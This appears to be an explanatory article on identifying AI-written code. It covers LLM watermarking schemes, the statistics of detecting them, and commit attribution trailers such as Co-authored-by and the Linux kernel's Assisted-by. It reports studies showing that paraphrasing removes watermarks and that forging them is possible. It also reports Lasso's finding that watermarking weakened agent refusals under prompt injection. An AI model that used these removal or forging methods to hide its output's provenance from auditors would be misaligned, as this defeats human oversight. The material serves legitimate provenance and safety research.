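Comments are the best place for a mark within code. One comment is usually too short to test, but a detector can combine all the comments in a commit. With 100 tokens of comments, the expected z is 4.8, higher than for the 600 tokens of code. Removing the comments would remove most of the evidence without affecting the program.

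A typical **commit message** from Claude Code would probably pass the threshold, although random variation would push about a quarter of such messages below it. The model can't choose the names of files and functions, so a message made up mainly of names would be less likely to pass. Copilot's median message is 14 words, or about 19 tokens, and nearly all of those tokens would have to be green for it to pass.

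**Short configuration changes** contain too few tokens for a detector to identify a watermark. In the failed checkout, the agent replaced 200 with 20, which is one or two tokens. Even if both were green, z would be only 1.4, and an unmarked change would score that high a quarter of the time. A longer key or a better detector would not help, because the engineer would still have only that number to test.

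**Structured logs** are long, but a model writes only part of them. The surrounding software adds timestamps, field names and tool results, which dilute the evidence as forced tokens do. Suppose a log of 20,000 tokens contains 1,000 tokens of the model's own prose, of which 70 percent are green. The whole log gives z = 2.8, while the prose alone gives 12.6. An investigator therefore has to separate out the model's words before testing them, and cannot rely on the log's role labels to identify them.

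## Do watermarks break code or change what an agent does?

Watermarks that push a model towards certain tokens do break code. In tests on small models, programs with these watermarks failed more often than programs without them. Claude's and Gemini's non-distortionary watermarks should not change an agent's average success rate, but with a fixed key they could still change which tool the agent picks on a particular task.

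### Where to put the mark

A green-list bonus can lift an unlikely token above the right one, so designers of code watermarks try to apply it where a different token would do little harm. *Who Wrote this Code?* introduced SWEET, which selects those places by entropy. Some later methods use a token's role in the program instead. STONE, which Kim, Park and Han describe in *Marking code without breaking it* (2026), never gives the bonus to syntax tokens such as keywords. CodeIP trains a second model to predict the type of the next token.

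Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, use the grammar of the programming language. Their Grammar-Driven Watermark, or GDW, works as follows:

1. It splits the vocabulary into a green and a red list, as in the original scheme.
2. A parser reads the code so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. Only green tokens that are also grammatical get the bonus.
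3. Names and values get twice the bonus of keywords, operators and punctuation, because the model usually has more choice there.

The parser has to allow for unfinished words. If a line of Python ends in "return", the next token may follow the keyword or extend it into a name such as "return_value".

The detector gives names and values double weight too. Suppose a function has 100 syntax tokens, 52 of them green, and 60 names and values, 42 of them green. The ordinary count gives z = 2.2, and the weighted count gives 2.8.

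But code can be grammatical and still wrong. The connection limit in the failed checkout is a value, so a scheme like GDW would apply its largest bonus there. Suppose the model gives the right number a probability of 99 percent and a wrong one 1 percent, and the basic bonus is δ = 2, doubled to 4 for values. If the wrong number is green and the right one red, the wrong one appears about 36 percent of the time. Averaged over all the ways of colouring the two numbers, it appears 9 percent of the time. A configuration file with many exact values could well fare worse than the Python, Java and Go code that Yu and colleagues tested.

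### Pass rates on short programming tasks

Most of the evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with tests for each answer. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of exercises that the model solves on its first attempt.

Yu and colleagues compared GDW with six other methods, using 200-token answers from three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They ran each method at many strengths, each time recording the pass rate and the detector's F1 score at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Their trade-off score is the average F1 over the range of pass rates that all the methods covered. If half the texts are marked, a score of 0.83 means the detector finds roughly 72 percent of the marked ones, and 0.70 means about 54 percent.

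Xu, Liu and Yin (2026), in *SynMark*, tested multi-bit watermarks, which carry a message such as a model or user number. Their message had 8 bits, enough for 256 numbers. SynMark splits it into two-bit blocks, and at each step a small neural network chooses which block the next token should help encode. The network bases this choice on the meaning of the code so far, so renaming a variable is less likely to scramble the message. When the model's first choice is a keyword, an operator or white space with a clear lead, SynMark keeps the bonus it gives to message-encoding tokens too small for another token to overtake it. When the lead is narrow, the full bonus applies and the choice may change.

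All results in the table are for HumanEval. The trade-off scores come from Yu and colleagues and are for ordinary random sampling. The other columns come from Xu and colleagues. Ranges cover the three models in each study.

| Method | Trade-off score | OpenCoder pass rate (40.2% unmarked) | CodeLlama pass rate (22.0% unmarked) | DeepSeek-Coder pass rate (34.8% unmarked) | Message bits recovered |
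|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original green list | 0.69–0.75 | – | – | – | – |
| SWEET | 0.72–0.78 | – | – | – | – |
| EWD | 0.71–0.80 | – | – | – | – |
| STONE | 0.67–0.68 | – | – | – | – |
| SynthID-Text | 0.70–0.71 | – | – | – | – |
| GDW | 0.74–0.83 | – | – | – | – |
| CodeIP | 0.72–0.81 | 26.8% | 6.1% | 2.4% | 69–77% |
| CredID | – | 26.8% | 7.3% | 16.5% | 69–82% |
| XMark | – | 25.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 75–84% |
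| MPAC | – | 23.8% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 77–83% |
| SynMark | – | 37.0% | 19.7% | 27.0% | 80–89% |

Figures can be compared within a column but not between the two studies. CodeIP, the only method in both, looks respectable in the first but very poor in the second, where DeepSeek-Coder solved 57 exercises without a mark and 4 with CodeIP's. The studies used different models, and Xu and colleagues ran each rival only at its recommended strength, with an 8-bit message.

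A method can also get a good trade-off score while breaking a lot of code. In one experiment by Yu and colleagues, pass rates ranged from 13.4 to 39.6 percent across watermark strengths. The average therefore includes strengths that nobody would deploy, where the pass rate was about two thirds lower than at the top of the range. The score does rank the methods, and GDW came first in every setting. On one model, GDW's score fell from 0.86 to 0.82 without the grammar check, and to 0.80 without the distinction between syntax and content.

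SynthID-Text scored low partly because of how the score was measured. Yu and colleagues varied the watermark's strength by changing the number of tournament rounds. In its non-distortionary form, extra rounds should leave the expected pass rate unchanged, so it can't trade quality for better detection. Its low score therefore mostly reflects weak detection in 200 tokens rather than damage to code.

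SynMark does much less harm than the other multi-bit methods, but DeepSeek-Coder still solved about 44 exercises with it, 13 fewer than without. The eight-bit message is also unreliable. If bit errors are independent, 80 percent accuracy per bit means that all eight are right only 17 percent of the time, and 89 percent accuracy means 38 percent. An auditor who used the message to identify the model or customer behind some code would get the wrong number more often than not.

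### From exercises to repositories

A HumanEval exercise requires only one function, but an agent's commit may need several to work together. SynMark reduced OpenCoder's successes by 8 percent. If a commit needs five functions and the losses are independent, it would succeed about a third less often. Agents also run tests and repair what fails, so the final code may suffer less, though the repairs take extra steps. They can't repair a mistake that the tests don't catch, as with the shop's connection limit.

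The percentages for small models don't apply to Claude or Gemini. Larger models usually have less entropy, which gives a watermark fewer chances to cause bugs, and these two providers' watermarks also work differently from those tested on the small models. Anthropic's claim that its mark acts only on arbitrary choices is convincing for a comment, but the watermarking software can identify an arbitrary choice only by the model's probabilities. If the model gives similar probabilities to a right and a wrong function argument, the software can't distinguish that from a choice between two synonyms.

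Speed is a smaller concern. Yu and colleagues measured how much watermarking slowed a 3-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. The original green list added 4.5 percent to the time per token, GDW 14 percent and SynthID-Text 21.5 percent. SynthID-Text's increase is about 4 milliseconds per token in research software, and would be a smaller share of a large model's time. Anthropic describes the effect on Claude's speed as negligible.

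### When a token picks the tool

An agent calls a tool by writing the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format. The harness reads this text and carries out the call. The same random draw that determines whether a comment says "avoid" or "prevent" can therefore determine whether the agent runs the tests or edits a file. *AgentMark* (2026), which hides its mark in an agent's choice of actions, separates that choice from how the agent carries out the action, such as which arguments it uses. A watermark in the wording can affect both the choice of action and how it is carried out.

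Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, measures this effect. The company ran six models with and without SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary form and compared the results in pairs. It tested whether the agents called tools correctly and whether the models refused harmful requests, with and without prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text the model will read, such as a web page or an issue report. Failing to refuse in that case is more serious for an agent, because it can act on the harmful request.

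Lasso found changes in both tool calls and refusals that depended on the model and the key. Refusals became weaker under prompt injection. Some changes partly cancelled out in the overall score, so Lasso also reported how often the marked and unmarked runs disagreed. On some models, they disagreed more than runs at two different temperatures did. Blanco (2026) reports in *Watermarking IA* that, under prompt injection, disagreement on refusals for Google's Gemma-3-27b rose from 6.0 to 23.5 percent, and compliance with harmful requests increased by as much as 12.5 percentage points. Blanco counts seven models, while Lasso counts six.

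Lasso sells security software for AI agents, including protection against prompt injection, so it benefits if customers believe that watermarks make agents less safe. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat its work. The idea is plausible, and academic experiments with two other watermarking schemes also found changes in what models refuse. Some models complied with harmful requests more often, while others began to refuse harmless ones.

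### How much disagreement is normal?

Two runs of the same model can give different results even without a watermark. Suppose an agent has a 90 percent chance of calling the right tool on each of 1,000 tasks. In two ordinary runs, it gets about 900 right each time. But about 90 tasks succeed only in the first run and about 90 only in the second, so about 18 percent of the results differ even though the average is the same. In general, if the chance of success is p, two independent runs differ on a share of about 2p(1 − p) of the tasks.

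Averaged over all possible keys, a non-distortionary watermarked run disagrees with an unmarked run exactly as often as a second unmarked run would, because without knowledge of the key the marked run is another random draw. Disagreement of 23.5 percent is therefore not alarming in itself, since two unmarked runs would disagree that often if the model refused each request 86 percent of the time. A temperature change is a useful comparison because developers make such changes without much worry, but it alters the probabilities themselves. A second unmarked run at the same temperature is a cleaner control.

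The net change is harder to attribute to chance. If the watermark had no effect on average, refusals lost and gained should roughly balance. With 200 prompts and 23.5 percent disagreement, the difference would usually stay within about 7 percentage points. A shift of 12.5 points would be unusual for a single comparison, though less so for the largest of many comparisons across models and keys.

### One key, many runs

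If a provider uses one key for a very large number of agent runs, an average over all possible keys can be misleading. Tool calls tend to open with the same few characters, so the four tokens before the tool's name may be identical in every run. SynthID-Text hashes those tokens with the key to score the candidates for the next token, so the scores may also be identical in every run.

Suppose an agent would run the tests first 90 percent of the time and edit the file first 10 percent of the time. In a tournament round where "edit" has the higher score, its chance rises from 10 to 19 percent. Where it has the lower score, its chance falls to 1 percent. After 30 rounds, the key nearly determines which action comes first. With roughly one key in ten, the agent edits first almost every time, and with most of the others it almost never does. The average over keys is still 10 percent, as it should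 be in theory, but a customer whose provider uses one of those one-in-ten keys gets an agent that almost always edits before running the tests.

Repeated-context masking helps only within one response, and an agent's next step is normally a new response. Whether Claude behaves this way depends on undisclosed settings, such as the number of rounds. The mechanism would fit Lasso's finding that the effect varies with the key. It could also affect refusals, because many begin with the same few words.

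Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. They start at a randomly chosen digit, so the moves are as unpredictable as die rolls. The comparison has to change for tool calls that follow the same four tokens, because these are like games that all start at the same digit, where the first player always gets the same number.

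Watermarks can also make retries less useful. If an agent has a 70 percent chance of solving a task, two independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 91 percent. But if the watermark key and an unchanged prompt lead to the same decisive choice both times, the chance stays at 70 percent. A benchmark that counts only first attempts, averaged over many tasks, would not reveal this loss.

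OpenAI's textGrain limits this effect. Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain paper, explained the idea in an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold", half of the keys could raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half could lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but any single key changes the odds. Some earlier schemes fix the word once the key and the context are known. textGrain caps how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up, so that repeated answers can still differ.

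### The providers' evidence

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all report no meaningful loss of quality from watermarking. Google's live trial on Gemini is the largest test. Anthropic reports that people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality, and that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. 樊 reports that OpenAI tested its Astra model with textGrain on several standard benchmarks and found no practically meaningful drop. A May 2026 study of marking methods by the European Commission (2026) also found that they do not significantly lower text quality.

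This evidence makes it unlikely that the providers' watermarks make written answers noticeably worse, but it leaves the question about agents mostly open. Chat ratings are as poor a guide to tool calls as they are to code. They are also averages, so they would stay level if the watermark improved one answer and worsened another by the same amount. OpenAI's benchmarks are more relevant because they have right and wrong answers, but their totals can also stay the same when some tasks improve and others get worse. Lasso's results and the providers' results can therefore both be correct.

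Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's API can run the same tasks with and without the watermark before deciding whether to use it. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, OpenAI announced on 5 October that the mark is optional in the API for selected models. The test should include two unmarked runs as a control and count changed tool calls as well as the total score. A marked run tests only the key OpenAI is using at the time.

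A provider can also use several keys, so an agent that makes a poor choice under one may make a better one under the next. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, presents a distortion-free watermark that uses multiple hidden sets of keys to keep repeated answers varied. Mistral reports that the watermark preserves output quality and keeps variety close to that of unmarked text. Extra keys make detection harder, because each one the detector tries is another chance for unmarked text to match by accident. The detector therefore needs stronger evidence before it reports a mark.

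## How far can a watermark detection be trusted?

A watermark detector can miss a mark or report one in text that has none. Misses are more likely when the text is short or someone has edited it. False alarms are rare for any single text, but they add up when an auditor scans a whole repository.

OpenAI tested textGrain with the detector set to mistakenly flag about 1 percent of unmarked passages. On psychology texts, Rijo reports, the detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages and 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially worse in mathematics, and code probably behaves more like mathematics than like psychology.

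Editing reduced detection much more than brevity did. 樊 reports that in another test with 400-token texts, the detector found 92 percent of the unedited texts, 66 percent after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and 17 percent after they replaced a quarter. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

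### Why small edits do so much damage

A token's score depends on that token and the ones before it (four in SynthID-Text's published experiments), so changing one token spoils up to five scores, its own and the next four. If scattered edits change a quarter of the tokens, only about 24 percent of the scores (0.75⁵) remain intact, and z drops from 5 to about 1.2. If a developer instead replaces one continuous quarter of the text, nearly three quarters of the scores remain intact, and z drops from 5 to about 3.7.

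Many routine steps in a pipeline make scattered edits. Python formatters such as black change quotation marks and line breaks throughout a file, and many teams run one on every commit. Renaming a variable changes every line that uses it. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MATRIX* that the new name may take five tokens where the old one took two.

Saving code to a file can remove part of its watermark. Suppose an agent writes its change as a patch, with a plus sign before each new line, and the harness strips the signs when it saves the code. The first four tokens of each line no longer have the context in which the model chose them. On lines of ten tokens, this invalidates about 40 percent of the scores unless the detector puts the plus signs back.

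Merging agent code with human code dilutes the watermark's pattern but leaves it intact. If 200 tokens from an agent have z = 5 on their own, a file that combines them with 600 tokens from people has z = 2.5. An auditor can avoid this by testing only the lines that a particular commit added, which Git can list.

### Marks in edited code

Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, tested what happens when someone removes the natural language from a model's answer to a HumanEval exercise. They compared SWEET, which is entropy-based; EWD, which gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection; and their own method, CODE ACROSTIC, which places its mark only after words on a secret list because the token after them is usually hard to predict. Nie and colleagues tested SWEET and their own method, MATRIX, on other edits.

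| Method | Edit | Detection before | Detection after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | Removing comments and explanations | 87% | 16% | Lin and colleagues |
| EWD | Removing comments and explanations | 87% | 21% | Lin and colleagues |
| CODE ACROSTIC | Removing comments and explanations | 85% | 35% | Lin and colleagues |
| SWEET | Renaming variables | 32–41% | 21% | Nie and colleagues |
| MATRIX | Renaming variables | 97–100% | 96–99% | Nie and colleagues |
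| MATRIX | Formatting with black | 97–100% | 97–100% | Nie and colleagues |
| MATRIX | Rewriting by GPT-4o | 97–100% | 51–54% | Nie and colleagues |

The figures of 85 to 87 percent are too optimistic for a repository. In the example Lin and colleagues print, the natural language is a paragraph that follows the function and explains how it works. A coding agent would normally put that paragraph in its reply to the developer, not in the file. The lower figures, for code alone, are probably closer to what an auditor would get.

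MATRIX survives ordinary edits much better because it doesn't depend on token choices. After the model finishes, a separate program rewrites the code to hide the mark both in variable names and in choices between equivalent constructions, such as two ways of writing a loop. The detector accepts a match in either place, which makes the mark hard to lose but also gives unmarked code two chances to match by accident. Nie and colleagues report fewer false alarms when they required both to match.

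MATRIX has practical drawbacks too. In the published example, it renames the variable `n` to `N` and `factorial` to `Factorial_val`, which breaks the usual Python naming style, so a reviewer or an automatic style check might well change the names back. It also needs syntactically valid code, so it can't test an arbitrary fragment, and most changes in a commit are fragments. In a test with a longer mark, it watermarked only 361 of 760 samples.

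PromptMark also puts its mark in names, by choosing their first letters. When Fahad and colleagues removed the comments, their detector still ranked a marked program above an unmarked one about 95 times in 100, down from 98. They expect systematic renaming or large refactoring to weaken detection more.

Edits can also corrupt the message that some watermarks carry. Xu and colleagues measured how many of SynMark's message bits the detector recovered from edited OpenCoder programs. It got 78 percent right after renaming, 80 percent after the addition of comments or code that never runs, and 64 percent after random transformations of the code's structure. Guessing would get 50 percent. If bit errors are independent, a detector that gets 64 percent of bits right would read a whole eight-bit message correctly about 3 percent of the time. The four rival methods did worse on all of these edits.

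*Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) marks a whole repository rather than individual files, hiding a 64-bit message in the way its modules are arranged. Reformatting, sorting imports, deleting every comment and renaming every local variable caused no errors in the message. Those tests did not include renaming files or top-level definitions, which changes the features the mark uses. This kind of mark could show that somebody copied a whole repository, but it is of little use for a single commit, which rarely changes how the modules are arranged.

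### Scanning 50,000 commits

A detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate flags about 500 of every 50,000 human-written commits. Suppose agents wrote another 3,100 commits in the same repository, close to the 5.9 percent share that Horikawa and colleagues found. If the detector catches 80 percent of those, it flags 2,480 agent commits along with the 500 human ones, so about one flag in six is wrong. If it catches 20 percent, which is more realistic for code without comments, it flags 620 agent commits and nearly half of all flags are wrong. An auditor who runs three such detectors from different vendors over the same commits gets almost 1,500 false alarms.

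*Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the US think tank Brookings, says a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is probably too high for many practical purposes, including spam filtering and education. A repository-wide scan needs a much lower rate. An average of one false alarm in 50,000 commits requires a rate of 0.002 percent, which raises the green-list threshold from z = 2.3 to z = 4.1. A 95 percent chance of no false alarms in those commits requires a rate of about one in a million, or z = 4.75.

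The table shows how this affects detection in unedited text, using the same assumed shares of free and green tokens as the earlier table of pipeline outputs.

| Output | Found at 1 in 100 | Found at 1 in 50,000 | Found at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 60 lines | 96% | 42% | 18% |
| Commit message, 65 words | over 99% | 69% | 37% |
| Block of comments, 40 tokens | 80% | 10% | 2% |
| Configuration change, 12 tokens | under 1% | never | never |

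An auditor can choose the detection threshold only if the detector gives a score. Mistral's detector returns a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would match the key at least as well as the text being tested. OpenAI's detector, as Rijo describes it, reports only whether it finds a watermark, so its users have to accept the error rate OpenAI has chosen. Mistral reports that its detector finds 91 to 95 percent of marked 256-token outputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, ahead of SynthID-Text and textGrain. Even at that rate, an auditor would get about 50 false alarms in 50,000 unmarked commits.

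These calculations assume that commits are independent, but real commits often share text. If a company's licence header happens to match the key, the detector may flag every commit that adds the header to a file. Removing repeated passages before the scan helps. An auditor can also estimate the false positive rate by scanning the repository's commits from before 2020, which can't contain any of these watermarks.

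A scan at the 1 percent rate can still show roughly how much marked text a repository contains. If all 50,000 commits were unmarked, the detector would usually flag between 455 and 545. If it flags 1,500, about 1,000 of those commits are probably marked. The auditor can report that number, but can't tell from the flags alone which ones are marked.

### Removing and forging a mark

People who want to remove a watermark can usually do so. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich used an off-the-shelf program to paraphrase watermarked Llama 2 texts of about 1,000 tokens. In over 90 percent of cases, the paraphrase kept the meaning and the detector no longer found the watermark. The same program succeeded only 2 and 26 percent of the time against two older green-list schemes.

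Forging SynthID-Text's mark was much harder than forging those of older schemes. Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful if it read well and passed a detector with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate. Their success rate was 4 percent at first and 15 percent with more effort, compared with over 80 percent for the older schemes. A second type of detector, trained on the marked model's own text, lowered the 15 percent to 5 percent. With enough text, statistical traces in the forgeries also distinguished them from genuinely marked text.

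If each score depends on more of the preceding tokens, the pattern is harder for a forger to learn, but an edit destroys more of it. A provider that wants its mark to survive editing may therefore have to make it easier to forge. The ETH Zurich attacks were general and not adapted to SynthID-Text, so attacks designed for it might work better.

Restricting access to the detector gives some protection against removing or forging a watermark. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, told 樊 that people with unlimited access could keep revising a text until the detector no longer found the mark. A forger without access can't tell which attempts have worked. But anyone who holds a watermark's secret key can both test for the mark and create it, so a company that runs SynthID's published code with its own key has to trust everyone with access to that key.

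### What an auditor can say

A positive result indicates that a Claude model probably generated or processed the text. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a developer writes a manual in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the mark may be strong even though the content is hers. If she only asks Claude to correct grammar and punctuation, the result may contain too few of Claude's words for detection.

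The auditor should also state the false-positive rate and how many texts were tested, because a positive result that is weak evidence in a scan of many texts can be strong evidence for a single text. In the failed checkout, the engineer has one suspicious pull request with a commit message of about fifty words. If she could use the right detector, a 1 percent false-positive rate would be low enough. On the assumptions in the table, the detector would find the mark in a marked message of that length about 98 percent of the time. If she initially put the chance that an agent wrote the message at 50 percent, a positive result would raise it to about 99 percent.

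But a mark in the message is evidence only about the message. The developer may have typed the number 20 himself and asked Claude to write the message.

According to 樊, OpenAI warns that its watermark can't show what share of a text came from AI, which account produced it, who is legally responsible or whether the content is true. 樊 recommends using a detection only as a reason for a person to look more closely. In a repository, that person could search for the run record or ask the developer.

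A negative result shows only that the detector found no mark from one provider. The text may come from another company's model, or from a model that had no watermark at the time. Anthropic adds that Claude's text may have no detectable mark after someone has heavily edited, paraphrased or translated it, or mixed it into other writing.

A negative result is most informative when the auditor knows that the model would have marked the text if it wrote it, and that nobody has edited the text since. If there is a 50 percent chance beforehand that a watermarked model wrote a 400-token text, a negative result lowers that chance to about 7 percent, based on OpenAI's figures. If someone may have replaced a quarter of the words, the chance falls only to 46 percent.

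## What do commit labels record, and how often are they missing or wrong?

Anyone with access to a repository can read a commit label without a key or a detector, and a label works for a one-character change as well as a long one. But nothing ties the label to the text it describes. Whether a commit has a label depends mostly on which tool the developer used, the tool's settings, and what happened to the commit message before or during the merge.

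### Three kinds of trailer

Most labels are Git trailers, and Git does not check whether they are true. Three forms are common for AI tools.

| Trailer | Example | Origin | Identifies the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authored-by | `Co-authored-by: Copilot` | GitHub's way of crediting several people for one commit | Yes, and sometimes the model |
| Assisted-by | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` | Linux kernel | No, only the analysis tools used beside it |
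| Generated-by | `Generated-by: GitHub Copilot` | Apache Software Foundation | Yes |

GitHub displays the people and tools named in a Co-authored-by line as co-authors of the commit. Searching for the line takes some care. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) used a case-insensitive search because agents also write "Co-Authored-By". It looked for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot" among authors and co-authors, which would also match a developer whose first name is Claude. People also use the line to credit each other, and it appeared in about 6 percent of the human commit messages that Horikawa and colleagues sampled.

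The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, recommends a Generated-by trailer in *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft. One of the draft's examples puts this line above the description of the change. Git recognises trailers only in the last paragraph of a message, so its trailer tools would miss the line. The example for code that a person has heavily edited mentions Copilot in an ordinary sentence and has no trailer.

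None of the three forms identifies the agent run, the lines the agent wrote or the instructions it had. Claude Code comes closer when a developer runs it in the cloud or by remote control, because it then adds a link to the session, according to VelvetShark. For an investigator with access to that session, the link is far more useful than the model's name.

### Default labels and how to turn them off

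| Tool | Label | How to turn it off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `Co-Authored-By` with the model's name | `"attribution": false` |
| Codex | Configurable, for example `Co-authored-by: Codex CI` | Leave `commit_attribution` empty |
| Cursor in the editor or on the command line | `Made-with: Cursor` | A separate setting for each |
| Cursor's cloud agents | `Co-authored-by: Cursor` | No setting at first |
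| Copilot in VS Code | `Co-authored-by: Copilot` | Off by default since version 1.119 |
| Crush | `Co-authored-by` | Set `trailer_style` to "none" |

DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* says that Claude Code adds a label to commits by default and gives the setting that removes it. VelvetShark warns that older versions of Claude Code reject this setting and then ignore the developer's whole settings file. Two developers with the same settings but different versions can therefore leave different labels, which matters to anyone who treats a missing label as evidence.

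Cursor's label can be hard to turn off. In the forum thread *Attribution settings not working*, a user complained that the label kept appearing after he had turned everything off. Cursor's staff replied that the editor, the command line and the versions built into other editors have separate switches. In another thread, *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations*, staff said that users could not yet turn off the label that cloud agents add.

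Codex lets a team keep several profiles, and an example in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) uses them to label commits from automated pipelines but not exploratory work. The configuration code of Crush, an open-source coding agent, accepts "co-authored-by", "assisted-by" or "none" as the trailer setting.

In the failed checkout, the developer had turned off Claude Code's co-author line. If he had left it on, the engineer would have learned that an agent took part and which model it used, but not what he had asked it to do.

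### Copilot's name on human work

In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code put Copilot's name on commits that people had written without it. The editor's setting for adding a Copilot co-author line was off by default in March, but a change on 16 April switched the default to "all", as Windows Central reports in *This could cost people their jobs*. Under "all", any use of Copilot triggered the line, including the short completions the editor suggests as someone types.

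heise online reports in *Microsoft forces "Co-Authored-by Copilot" in commits* that users soon complained that the line appeared even when they had not used Copilot. Windows Central found that it also appeared for users who had disabled all of the editor's AI features. Users had little chance to notice the line, because VS Code added it after they had finished the commit message and did not show it in the message editor. It's FOSS describes a developer who discarded Copilot's suggested message, wrote his own, and still found Copilot listed as co-author in the commit history.

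Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change at Microsoft, apologised. TechRadar reports that he agreed the editor should not credit AI with changes it had not made, promised a fix, and turned the default off again in version 1.119. Horikawa and colleagues note that the default changed in three consecutive releases. A rise or fall in Copilot labels during those months may therefore reflect only which version people had installed.

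False labels are identical to true ones, so an auditor can't separate them by reading the history. They are also awkward to correct, because Git calculates a commit's identifier partly from its message. Correcting the message changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one, and everyone with a copy of the repository has to adjust. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has an open request in one of its repositories to remove a Copilot label that VS Code added by mistake. Many projects would probably leave the false label in place, which could hurt a developer whose employer forbids AI-written code.

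### Can a tool be an author?

Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, now discourages contributors from naming agents as co-authors. The contributor sedited proposed this in *Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* (2026) on 24 July, seven reviewers agreed, and a maintainer merged it the next day. Sedited argued that a co-author should be able to understand the whole commit, and that naming an agent weakens the contributor's own duty to understand it. The reviewer l0rinc compared agents to compilers and proofreading software, which nobody credits, and suggested that a developer who feels the need to credit an agent may not have understood its output well enough. He added that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 had proofread his comment but were not its co-authors.

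A developer's blog post, *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025), instead gives settings that make Claude Code both the author and the committer of its commits, so that the history shows at a glance which ones came from the agent. This is more candid than crediting the agent in a line at the bottom of a commit message under a person's name. But Git has only those two name fields, and with these settings neither one names the person who was running the agent.

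*"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, a second unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, allows Co-authored-by for a tool. Under US law only a person can be an author, as an appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, but the draft treats the tag as a record of where the code came from, not as a legal claim. It also mentions a proposed trailer, ai-assisted-by, that would avoid the ambiguity.

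The Linux kernel keeps the two matters apart, which seems the better solution. Every kernel patch needs a Signed-off-by line, with which the contributor certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility. Assisted-by then records the tool and makes no claim about authorship. (A Signed-off-by line is itself only typed text; a cryptographically signed commit is a separate thing.)

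In a message to the developers of KDE, a large family of free desktop software, Muite (2026) writes that a number of KDE projects refuse AI-generated code, mainly for licensing and ethical reasons, while a few of those that accept it name the agent as co-author. Contributors who use AI despite a ban have a strong reason to remove the label, so a missing label in these projects is especially weak evidence that no AI was used.

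### The kernel drops the model's name

The kernel's rule grew out of a meeting of its maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS, in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that people must take responsibility for every patch and disclose the tools they used. The written policy, which arrived with Linux 7.0, called for a tag naming the agent and the model's version, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". The proposed text for the submission guide, *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, warned contributors that leaving out the tag might impede acceptance.

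On 1 July 2026, the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing the agent and model names in commit labels with the word "LLM". He argued in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) that the names gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. He would have preferred to drop the disclosure rule entirely.

Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Maintainers could find the commits a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether either use would ever prove useful. Mark Brown (2026) gave a more immediate reason, which was that knowing the tool helps maintainers assess a patch, but Brauner replied that this information was useless to them.

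Others thought the task mattered more than the model. Jori Koolstra (2026) argued that what someone used an LLM for may affect how a reviewer approaches the patch, but that reviewers learn little from knowing only that one was used. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) had already set up his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This label is more useful to reviewers, provided the agent or the developer describes the work correctly.

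The strongest argument for abolishing the rule was that people ignored it. Jeff Layton submitted a rival patch to remove it because the tags were incomplete and nobody had a clear purpose for them. After a day of discussion, Brauner observed that most participants seemed to prefer removal. Corbet agreed that the kernel should either enforce the rule or drop it. He counted 706 commits with an Assisted-by tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 percent of the total, and asked his colleagues what they thought the true share of AI-assisted patches was.

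On 22 July, Corbet reposted Brauner's patch to see whether there was consensus. He said at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches, and asked whether the shorter form would end that. Several developers, including Layton, approved it. The kernel's development documentation now asks for "Assisted-by: LLM", followed by any specialised analysis tools.

As a result, kernel maintainers can no longer run either of the searches Corbet described. After a ruling against one model, they would have to consider every tagged commit, including those made with other models. The full names would still have given them only a partial list, because some contributors never added a tag and some maintainers removed it. A company that controls its developers' settings can enforce the longer form and has more to gain from it.

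### When labels are missing

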